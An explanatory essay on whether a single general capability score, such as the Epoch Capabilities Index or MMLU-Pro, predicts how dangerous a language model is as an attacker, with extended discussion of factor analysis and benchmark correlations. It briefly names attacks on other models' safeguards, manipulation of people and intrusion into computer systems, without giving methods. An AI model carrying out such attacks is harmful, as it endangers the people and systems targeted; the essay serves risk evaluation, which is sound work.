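# Does a single general capability score predict how dangerous a language model is as an attacker?

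## What the score measures and what counts as an attacker

A general capability score is one number that summarises how well an AI language model does on many tests. Language models learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, on anything from school arithmetic to repairs in real software projects. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so combining the results into one number loses less information than one might expect. People use these scores to rank models and track how fast they improve, and some also use them to judge how much harm a model could do as an attacker.

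Two models make that last use easier to judge. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had a general score of 166 from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two models would succeed about equally often at the same hundred attacks, anyone could predict the attacking power of next year's models from a chart of general progress. If not, attacking power would have to be tested separately, which is expensive and sometimes requires human subjects.

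### Three kinds of attack

The answer may depend on the target. A model can attack another model by getting it to break the rules its developer trained into it. It can attack a person by manipulating them into believing or doing something that serves the attacker, such as sending money or handing over a password. Or it can attack a computer system by finding and using a flaw to gain unauthorized access. Real operations mix these (a break-in often starts with an email that fools an employee), but the skills differ enough that a model could plausibly be good at one kind of attack and mediocre at another.

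The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attack goals that the attacker achieves against a target. Success is easiest to check with computer systems, since the attacker either has the protected file or does not. When the target is another model, somebody has to judge whether its answer broke the rule, and people disagree about borderline answers. When the target is a person, success means a change in belief or behaviour, and experimenters cannot freely deceive people. So a 40% success rate against chatbots is hardly comparable to a 40% success rate against web servers.

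The targets also differ in whether they have a general capability score. If the target is a language model, a researcher can subtract its score from the attacker's and call the difference a capability gap. This isn't possible for a bank clerk, who has no score on the same scale, or for a mail server, which has no capability in that sense.

### Ability and danger

Two models that are equally good at all three may still differ in how dangerous they are. Ability is what a model can achieve when somebody sets it up well and it attempts the task. Danger also depends on whether the model will attempt the task, what safeguards are around it, and who has access to it.

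Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026, as Deutscher reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (2026). According to a software directory entry, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it, while Mythos is reserved for approved security and life-science organisations. A test of raw ability should therefore give both the same result. Which one adds more danger depends on how well the safeguards work and how careful the vetting is, and no benchmark of general capability measures either.

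OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This finding is about the model's ability, but it is easy to misread as a finding about how dangerous the model is. OpenAI still launched the model, presumably because it believes its safeguards keep the danger well below what the ability alone would imply.

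Refusals can also distort the capability score itself. When independent testers tried Claude Fable 5, an earlier release, Anthropic's protective filters flagged some of the test questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that most testers used the model through its programming interface, where a flagged question produced a refusal. The tester could then pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count it as a failure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded the switch to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its ten-test index. Counting 8% of tasks as failures would lower an average score by up to 8 percentage points, with no change in what the model can do. Refusals affect attack tests in the same way. A model that declines to attack gets a success rate of zero, and unless testers read the transcripts, they can't distinguish it from a model that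 tried and failed.

### How many results become one number

A general capability score depends on the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Correlation measures how closely the results on two benchmarks follow this pattern. To calculate it, we first convert each model's result on each benchmark to a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the result lies above or below the average for that benchmark. (The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average, and its square is the variance.) We then multiply each model's two standard scores together and average the products over all the models. The correlation is +1 if the standard scores agree perfectly, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and −1 if one benchmark exactly reverses the other. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively,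 researchers who study human intelligence call the pattern a positive manifold.

If the results all correlate positively with one another (a positive manifold), a weighted sum of them will carry much of the information in all of them. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures the largest possible share of the total variance. The squares of its weights must add up to 1, because otherwise choosing bigger weights would inflate the variance.

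A small case shows how the arithmetic goes. Take five benchmarks, each in standard scores, and let every pair correlate at 0.8. No benchmark differs from the others, so all five get the same weight, 1/√5. The variance of the plain sum of the five is 5 (each benchmark's own variance, which is 1) plus 20 × 0.8 (each benchmark paired with each of the other four), or 21. The weights of 1/√5 divide that by 5:

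$$\lambda_1 = \frac{5 + 20 \times 0.8}{5} = 1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$$

The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 4.2. The five standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 5, so the first component accounts for 4.2/5, or 84%, of it. The other four components account for 4% each.

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. With five tests, the share falls to 60% if the correlations are 0.5 instead of 0.8. It is still 20% if they are zero, because the largest of five components always explains at least a fifth. A first component that explains 40% of the variance would therefore be unimpressive for five tests but rather impressive for fifty.

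A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the component. In the example, every loading is √0.84, or about 0.92, but some real benchmarks have much higher loadings than others.

The loading determines how much two models with the same general score can be expected to differ on a single test. Its square is the share of the test's variance that the component accounts for, here 84%. The remaining 16% corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.16 = 0.4. If two models have identical component scores and the unexplained parts of their results are independent, the gap between them on any one of the five benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57. On a benchmark where models' results have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical gap is 8 or 9 points. On an attack test that has the same standard deviation but was not among the five and loads at only 0.6, the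 component accounts for 36% of the variance, and the typical gap grows to about 17 points.

The main numerical question about Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore how strongly success at attacking loads on the general score, and whether the remainder is noise or a specific ability, such as persuasion or exploit writing, that could be measured separately. A large first component among ordinary benchmarks does not settle this, because the attack test may not correlate with them as they do with each other. It also does not show why the benchmarks correlate. Statisticians often posit a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for what the tests have in common, but the component is only a sum computed from the results and would exist whatever the causes were.

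### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components work best with a complete table, in which every model has a result on every benchmark, but no such table exists for language models. New models soon get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, so developers stop reporting those results, and nobody runs old models on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Its method for handling the missing results is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known general capability score.

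The method gives each model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is then

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is nearly flat at 0% well below that point and at 100% well above it, so a benchmark distinguishes between models only in the middle stretch, which is shorter when the slope is steeper. A computer starts from the same values for everything and adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual results, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can thus be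 compared if other models link the benchmarks they took.

The equation does not fix the scale. Its predictions stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI therefore had to choose two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, and set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This means a model at 165 is not "10% more capable" than GPT-5. Differences between scores are meaningful, though, and in theory ten points should be an equally large step anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

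The two anchor models' scores are enough to estimate a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI has published their results on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition: 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87% for GPT-5. The logit, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), undoes the logistic function and converts these percentages to an unbounded scale, where they become −2.59 and 1.90. The models are 20 index points apart, so the difference of 4.49 gives a slope of about 0.22 per point. The curve crosses 50% at about 141.5, which is the benchmark's difficulty. The same calculation gives a difficulty of about 156 for FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems on which the anchors scored 1% and 25%.

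Epoch fits its curves to all the models at once, and its data show why fitting a curve to two models is not enough. The two-anchor curve predicts 34% on the competition problems for a model with a capability score of 138.6. Three models in the table have about that score, within 0.02 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.1, answering without extended reasoning, got 40% of the problems right, OpenAI's o3-mini got 64%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 73%. Whatever its slope and difficulty, a curve gives only one expected result for a capability of 138.6, so it must miss at least one of the three by 16 points or more. Chance will account for part of the spread, since a competition paper has few questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got nearly twice as many problems right as Claude Opus 4.1. If models with equal general scores can differ this much in mathematics, which the index includes, they can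 surely do so in persuasion or hacking.

Claude Opus 4.1 appears in the same table a second time, with a budget for extended reasoning. That setting changed its general score by only 2 points, to 140.6, but raised its result on the competition problems from 40% to 69%. A score therefore describes a model in a particular configuration, and an attacker can choose the configuration.

Ho and colleagues treat capability as a single number because that was the simplest thing to try, though they acknowledge that it is "of course" not one. The approach still worked fairly well. The average R², the share of the variation in actual results that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40, where 1 is perfect. The errors followed a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted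 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

The same pattern persisted among much stronger models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Epoch also scores models on single domains, and on software engineering the order reversed, with Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. For questions about one domain, that domain's score is a better guide than the general score, where one exists. Epoch now publishes a cybersecurity score, which draws on many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

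The index depends on which benchmarks go into it, and Ho and colleagues think theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Because the method works with whole benchmarks and not single questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained only for a certain kind of attack could be an example.

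Existing scores also change, because each new batch of results alters the fit for every model. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.9 in a fit whose newest models date from September 2025, and 140.6 in a later Epoch AI fit with models up to the summer of 2026. Any study that matches attack results to index values therefore needs to record which fit it used.

The scores are also imprecise. In that later fit, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of it and had similar intervals, so we can't reliably tell which of the three was ahead. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5's interval spans more than five months of progress.

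Hong (2026) tried the two models that currently lead the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### One broad test as a stand-in

An index like this needs results from several benchmarks for each model (Epoch requires at least four), and a researcher comparing dozens of models, many of them small or obscure, may not have them. An easier alternative is to run every model on one broad test and use the result as its general capability score.

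MMLU-Pro is a natural choice for the score. It has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). Its predecessor, MMLU, mostly tested knowledge. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reports that it has more questions that require reasoning, leaves out trivial and faulty ones, and offers ten answer options instead of four. Across 24 prompt styles, rewording the prompt shifted a model's result by about 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU.

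Using a single benchmark is a special case of the same model. Ho and colleagues point out that with only one benchmark, one can set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so a model's capability is the logit of its result. A model with 60% on MMLU-Pro gets 0.41 and a model with 80% gets 1.39, a gap of 0.98. The same gain in percentage points adds more to the logit near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

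With so many questions, sampling error is small. The standard error for a model at 80% is under half a percentage point. The score is less reliable at the two ends of the scale. Guessing among ten options yields 10%, so very weak models cluster there however much they differ. Near the top, small shifts in the score matter more. A 2-point shift from the wording of the prompt equals 0.08 logits for a model at 50% and about 0.25 for a model at 90%. A single test therefore measures strong models worst, and those are the models whose attacks people worry about most. The ECI largely avoids this problem because it can add harder benchmarks as models approach the top scores on old ones.

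Ho and colleagues tested how well their combined score and individual benchmarks predict METR's time horizons, which they did not use to fit the combined score. The combined score reached an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a single test of science questions, reached 0.75 after the same logit transformation. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, so the high figure could easily be luck. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench the value was negative, which means that guessing the average for every model would have been more accurate. A single test can evidently be a good predictor or a useless one, and its subject is a poor guide to which. Time horizons are largely about software tasks, yet SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair, was among the worst predictors. MMLU-Pro consists of academic questions with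 ten answer options, which don't resemble an attack, so its value for predicting one depends entirely on how closely MMLU-Pro scores correlate with success at attacking.

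## How much of the difference between models one factor explains

Since 2023, about ten studies have looked for common dimensions in tables of benchmark results. Most found one dominant dimension, and their estimates of how much of the difference between models it explains range from half to nine tenths. How reliable those estimates are and what explains the remaining differences both matter for predicting attacks.

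The percentages are not all shares of the same quantity. The share that a principal component explains is a share of everything that varies, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the results come from:

$$z_{ij} = a_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *z* is the standard score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, *g* is the model's position on the general factor, *a* is the benchmark's loading, and *e* is a remainder specific to that benchmark. With several factors, each factor has its own loading. Some authors report a factor's share of the total variance. Others leave out the remainders and report its share of the variance the benchmarks have in common, which makes the same factor look bigger.

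Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. The usual one is parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those from the random tables.

### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these studies, found three factors. It analysed the results of 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. A procedure that weighs fit against complexity favoured three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance, and none explained more than 33% alone. They also correlated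 with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie all three. The result is statistically weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because 29 models are very few for 27 tasks and the three factors reproduced the correlations poorly.

They found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50), a result that has reappeared in later work. If training can improve one ability while weakening another, a single score will not show it.

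Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models and found a much stronger general factor. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from the Hugging Face repository and kept 591 after discarding near-duplicates. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical studies of people. The general factor explained 65.6% of the total variance, but it did not fit the data well enough by itself, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

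Their 12 tests were also less varied than that number suggests. Nine used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three that covered factual knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Splitting one benchmark into several tests tends to make a general factor look stronger.

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead use a few principal components of the model's benchmark results to predict its performance on new tasks. This is the closest precedent for predicting attack success from a general capability score. Kearns objects that the leading component is mostly a proxy for model size, so the method still partly predicts performance from size.

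### Newer models

The general factor is just as strong among recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

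MMLU-Pro had the eighth-highest loading of the ten, at 0.825. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variance each benchmark has in common with the general factor, which is 68% for MMLU-Pro and 89% for GPQA Diamond. A study that uses MMLU-Pro as its general capability score is therefore using a rather noisy measure.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same firm's leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The leaderboard had enough results for 421 configurations, counting a model once for each level of reasoning effort at which the firm tested it. Only 96 configurations had results on all 12 benchmarks. Among those, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Both analyses used this firm's results, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

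Zhu focused mainly on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. These did not form a separate factor, although they look very different from exam questions. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. This is mildly encouraging for predicting attacks from a general score, because breaking into a computer system resembles a long practical task more than an exam.

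Other studies keep more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), describes a small number of skill-like factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu puts the number at eight and points out that the paper used a looser rule for keeping factors than parallel analysis. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis keeps up to three. The rule and the choice of tests evidently affect how many factors are kept, but not whether there is a large first factor.

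Epoch AI took a simpler approach and measured how closely benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring these gives roughly 62% and 46% of the variance in ranks. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore a somewhat better guide to its rank on another if both are in the same category. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the correlations for those pairs are very uncertain. Epoch's write-up also gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and swaps the two medians in one passage.

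### Removing the effect of release dates

Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the models come from a long enough period, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch warns about this effect of release dates in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come in the same order on almost any test.

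In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how much of the general factor comes from release dates. He collected published results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but most models lacked results on some of them. His main analysis covers the 19 models with results on five tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores.

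For each test, he then fitted a straight line of scores against release dates and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone explained between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The ten correlations between tests were all still positive after this adjustment, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. So a model that scores high for its release date on one test usually does so on the others.

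Two other analyses found reductions of a similar size. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation on the first of three extracted factors. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu reports that when Kearns corrected for model size on a leaderboard of open models, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

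The same correction matters for attacks. If researchers test models released over five years as attackers, attack success will correlate with the general score even if the only connection is that both have risen over time. That correlation is enough for a rough forecast of next year's models, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month. Only a comparison of models of similar age, or a correction like Krakauer's, can show whether the score helps with that choice.

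### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed each separately, leaving out GPQA Diamond so that more models had complete results.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
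| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all trained bigger models on more data, and then began to specialise. The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The samples are far too small to establish this. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, which destroys any real correlation, and one shuffle in twenty still produced a first component of 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one. Krakauer also says that more data are needed to confirm the second factor he sees in this period.

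The evidence for a drop between the two middle periods is slightly stronger. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer thinks the periods are too short for release dates to explain the drop. But the earlier one lasted 13 months, and he estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so release dates could easily have inflated the 92%. Ceiling effects are another possible cause, since a test that nearly every model passes has little variance to share with other tests. When he added the models one by one in order of release instead of splitting them into periods, the first component's share on the four tests never fell below 90%.

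The paper also contains some inconsistent figures. It reports 28 positive correlations among eight tests, which is the right number of pairs, but elsewhere attributes the 28 to six tests, which have only 15 pairs. It says that 42% of the table is filled, but its counts (246 of 546 cells) give 45%. A more consequential problem is the second eigenvalue it lists for the last period, 1.88, which is well above the cut-off of 1 that researchers often use. The eigenvalues of four standardised tests must add up to 4. If the first accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, only 1.44 remains for the other three combined.

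The likely cause is a software convention that multiplies every eigenvalue by *n*/(*n*−1), where *n* is the number of models. Removing this multiplier lowers the eigenvalue for four models from 1.88 to 1.41, which is still above 1. For the first period's three models, it lowers the eigenvalue from 1.24 to 0.83, which is below 1, so the apparent second factor there disappears. The percentages in the table don't change.

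### What the first factor leaves out

If the remaining differences between models with the same general score were only noise, nobody could improve on that score by measuring anything else.

Krakauer subtracted the first component from scores on the five tests and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated positively, at 0.59, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. Correlations between tests in different pairs were mostly negative, the strongest being −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution, and infers that, apart from the general factor, improving one skill weakens another.

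That inference goes too far, because subtracting the component makes negative correlations unavoidable. The component is close to a plain average of the five tests, and a model can't be above its own average on all of them. If the tests have equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average leftover correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24. A model that improves on every test, but a little less on school arithmetic, would still contribute to the negative correlations.

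The grouping itself is more credible because it also appears when he removes only the effect of release dates. GSM8K then correlates with HumanEval at 0.90, and MATH with GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K correlates with GPQA Diamond at 0.47. However, the sample is only 19 models, and parallel analysis did not retain a second component.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a different second dimension in a broader set of tests. It uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, restricted to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results, and estimates each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component explains only about half of the variance. In a set of 20 tests or more, that corresponds to an average correlation between tests of just under 0.5, well below the figures from Artificial Analysis's data. The wider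 range of tests, which includes video and operating a computer desktop, probably accounts for some of the difference.

The second component gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but Epoch thinks it reflects a real choice, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on long tasks with software tools.

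Later data support that reading. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than their general score would suggest, and the recent ones still do. They scored lower than it would suggest in mathematics, but the difference was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A developer's models can therefore keep a relative strength in one domain for years while a relative weakness in another fades, so correcting a general score for a developer's known strengths requires recent data.

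### Studies of the general and specific parts together

Krakauer and Epoch first extract a general dimension and then examine what is left. A bifactor model estimates both parts at once. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted one to answers from more than 4,000 entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers open models and six benchmarks. They worked with single questions instead of whole benchmarks. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* of benchmark *k* correctly is

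$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j\, g_i + c_j\, s_{ik} - b_j\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, *g* is the model's general ability, *s* is its specific ability on that benchmark, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The numbers *a* and *c* express how strongly the question depends on each ability. A model can thus answer an MMLU-Pro question correctly because it is generally capable or because it is good at MMLU-Pro in particular.

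The researchers compared the bifactor model with five other structures, including one with only a general factor. The bifactor model was better at predicting answers they had held back. Given a correct and an incorrect answer chosen at random, it gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general factor alone. General ability rose steadily with model size. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro also rose with size, but about half as steeply and less consistently. An MMLU-Pro score therefore reflects both general ability and something else that larger models tend to have, which Hardy and colleagues take to be knowledge.

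Training improved some specific abilities and weakened others, much as Burnell and colleagues had found. Entries set up for chat-style instructions were much better at the specific skill of following instructions, but worse at a kind of loose reasoning about stories.

Separating the parts also changed the ranking. The order by general ability correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's order. Of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, about 90% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. A general score may therefore be adequate for sorting models into broad bands but unreliable for identifying the very best, and the risk from attacks depends heavily on the best models.

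Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. In a second test of it, Zhu removed each of the 12 benchmarks in turn and predicted its results from the other 11, first with one factor and then with three. For the four work-like benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Guessing the average for every model gives an error of about 1 on this scale, so the extra factors explained nearly 4% of the variance. They also improved the predictions for the eight academic benchmarks.

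Psychologists call such an improvement incremental validity, meaning how much a second measure adds to a prediction made from the first. The improvement here is real but small, and it appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. The other work-like benchmarks also remained among the predictors, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a stricter test. It would also have been closer to predicting attack ability, where a researcher often has a general score but no results from similar tests.

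Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also chose the number of factors by how well they predicted results. Their table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They hid some of the known results and tried to recover them, and the error was lowest with two factors. From a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, they predicted its other results with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. Half of the errors are larger than that, and the median gives little indication of how large the worst ones are. It also applies to the kind of benchmark that companies publish. (The paper misquotes Ilić and Gignac's figure of 66% as 85%.)

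It is harder to say how far the general factor extends beyond such benchmarks. Epoch suggests checking whether a test unlike anything in the training data still correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' combined results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the correlation was 0.09 for one component, visual puzzles in which the model completes a pattern. With ten models, the true correlation for these puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that some abilities are mostly unrelated to the general factor.

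### Why models are not independent subjects

All of these methods come from research on people, who are separate individuals, whereas many language models are copies of one another with small changes. Hardy and colleagues point out that much of the leaderboard consists of fine-tuned versions (existing models with some further training), merged versions and compressed versions of a few base models. Counting each as a new subject makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the base models with the most derived versions. Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing near-duplicates, which left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and got very similar results each time. Duplicates alone therefore don't explain the general factor, but its margin of error is wider than it would be if all the models were independent.

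Models from different companies are not independent either. Krakauer notes that they learn from overlapping internet text, so two tests may correlate because the same text helps with both. The companies also use similar architectures and copy each other's training methods. Scores still vary by developer. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the identity of the contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores and the architecture for about 4%.

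The most important difference from research on people is that model developers know the tests and work to improve results on several of them at once. If every developer works on mathematics, coding and science questions together, those results will rise together, whether or not the skills have anything in common. Some of the gains may not reflect greater skill. Kearns describes how models can memorise test questions that appear in their training data, and how companies can choose which results to publish.

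This limits what we can infer about attacks from correlations among public benchmarks. Scores on a benchmark will tend to follow the general factor if every major developer tries to raise them. Developers have no shared target for manipulating people or getting past another model's safeguards, and some train their models to refuse such tasks, so success at these tasks may follow the general factor less closely.

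## What a general factor shows and how well it predicts

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have argued since 1904 about why. They call the general factor they extract from this pattern *g*, but they disagree about what it is. Krakauer separates two meanings of the term. Psychometric *g* is a summary of the correlations between test scores, while psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes them. A factor analysis of benchmark results can only find psychometric *g*, but anyone who uses a general capability score to forecast attacks may be assuming psychological *g* without noticing.

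### One cause for every test

The case for a single cause began with Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904). He tested how well 24 village schoolchildren could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with three people's ratings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38.

Errors of measurement weaken a correlation, so Spearman estimated how high this one would be if the measurements were perfect. The intelligence gradings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25. He divided the average by the square root of their product:

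$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.02$$

Spearman took this to be a perfect correlation. He concluded that what the intelligence gradings had in common was the same as what the sensory tests had in common. The figure from a second school was almost the same. But a true correlation can't exceed 1, and with so few children the real value could easily have been well below 1.

His other argument came from a regularity in the correlations. If each test depends on one general factor plus a remainder of its own, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is the product of their loadings:

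$$r_{jk} = a_j\, a_k$$

Any two tests' correlations with the other tests should then be in a constant ratio. At a preparatory school, music's correlations with French, English, mathematics and pitch discrimination were between 61% and 73% of those of classics. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and argued that it was far too regular to be chance.

He left some room for other explanations. He wrote that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and he found that similar subjects share something beyond that. What two Latin papers had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French papers had in common. He came close to the question about attackers when he hoped that examiners would one day work out how much general intelligence matters for a particular post, compared with specific abilities, honesty or zeal.

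### Many small causes

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the same regularity can appear when no general factor exists. He used dice. A test score is the total of the dice that belong to the test, and two tests correlate if some dice count towards both. If one test uses *n*₁ dice, the other uses *n*₂, and they share *s*, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

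Tests that draw on overlapping skills can produce a strong general factor even if no skill counts towards every test and no skill influences any other. Suppose there are ten independent skills, which vary at random from one model to the next, and five tests. Test A uses every skill except 1 and 2, test B every skill except 3 and 4, and so on up to test E, which leaves out 9 and 10. Each test uses eight skills and any two tests share six, so every correlation is 6/8, or 0.75. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the first principal component accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the variance. Zhu found about the same share in real benchmarks.

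A model with a high general score still has a high total across the ten skills, because each skill counts towards exactly four of the five tests and the test scores therefore add up to four times that total. However, two models can reach the same total with quite different skills.

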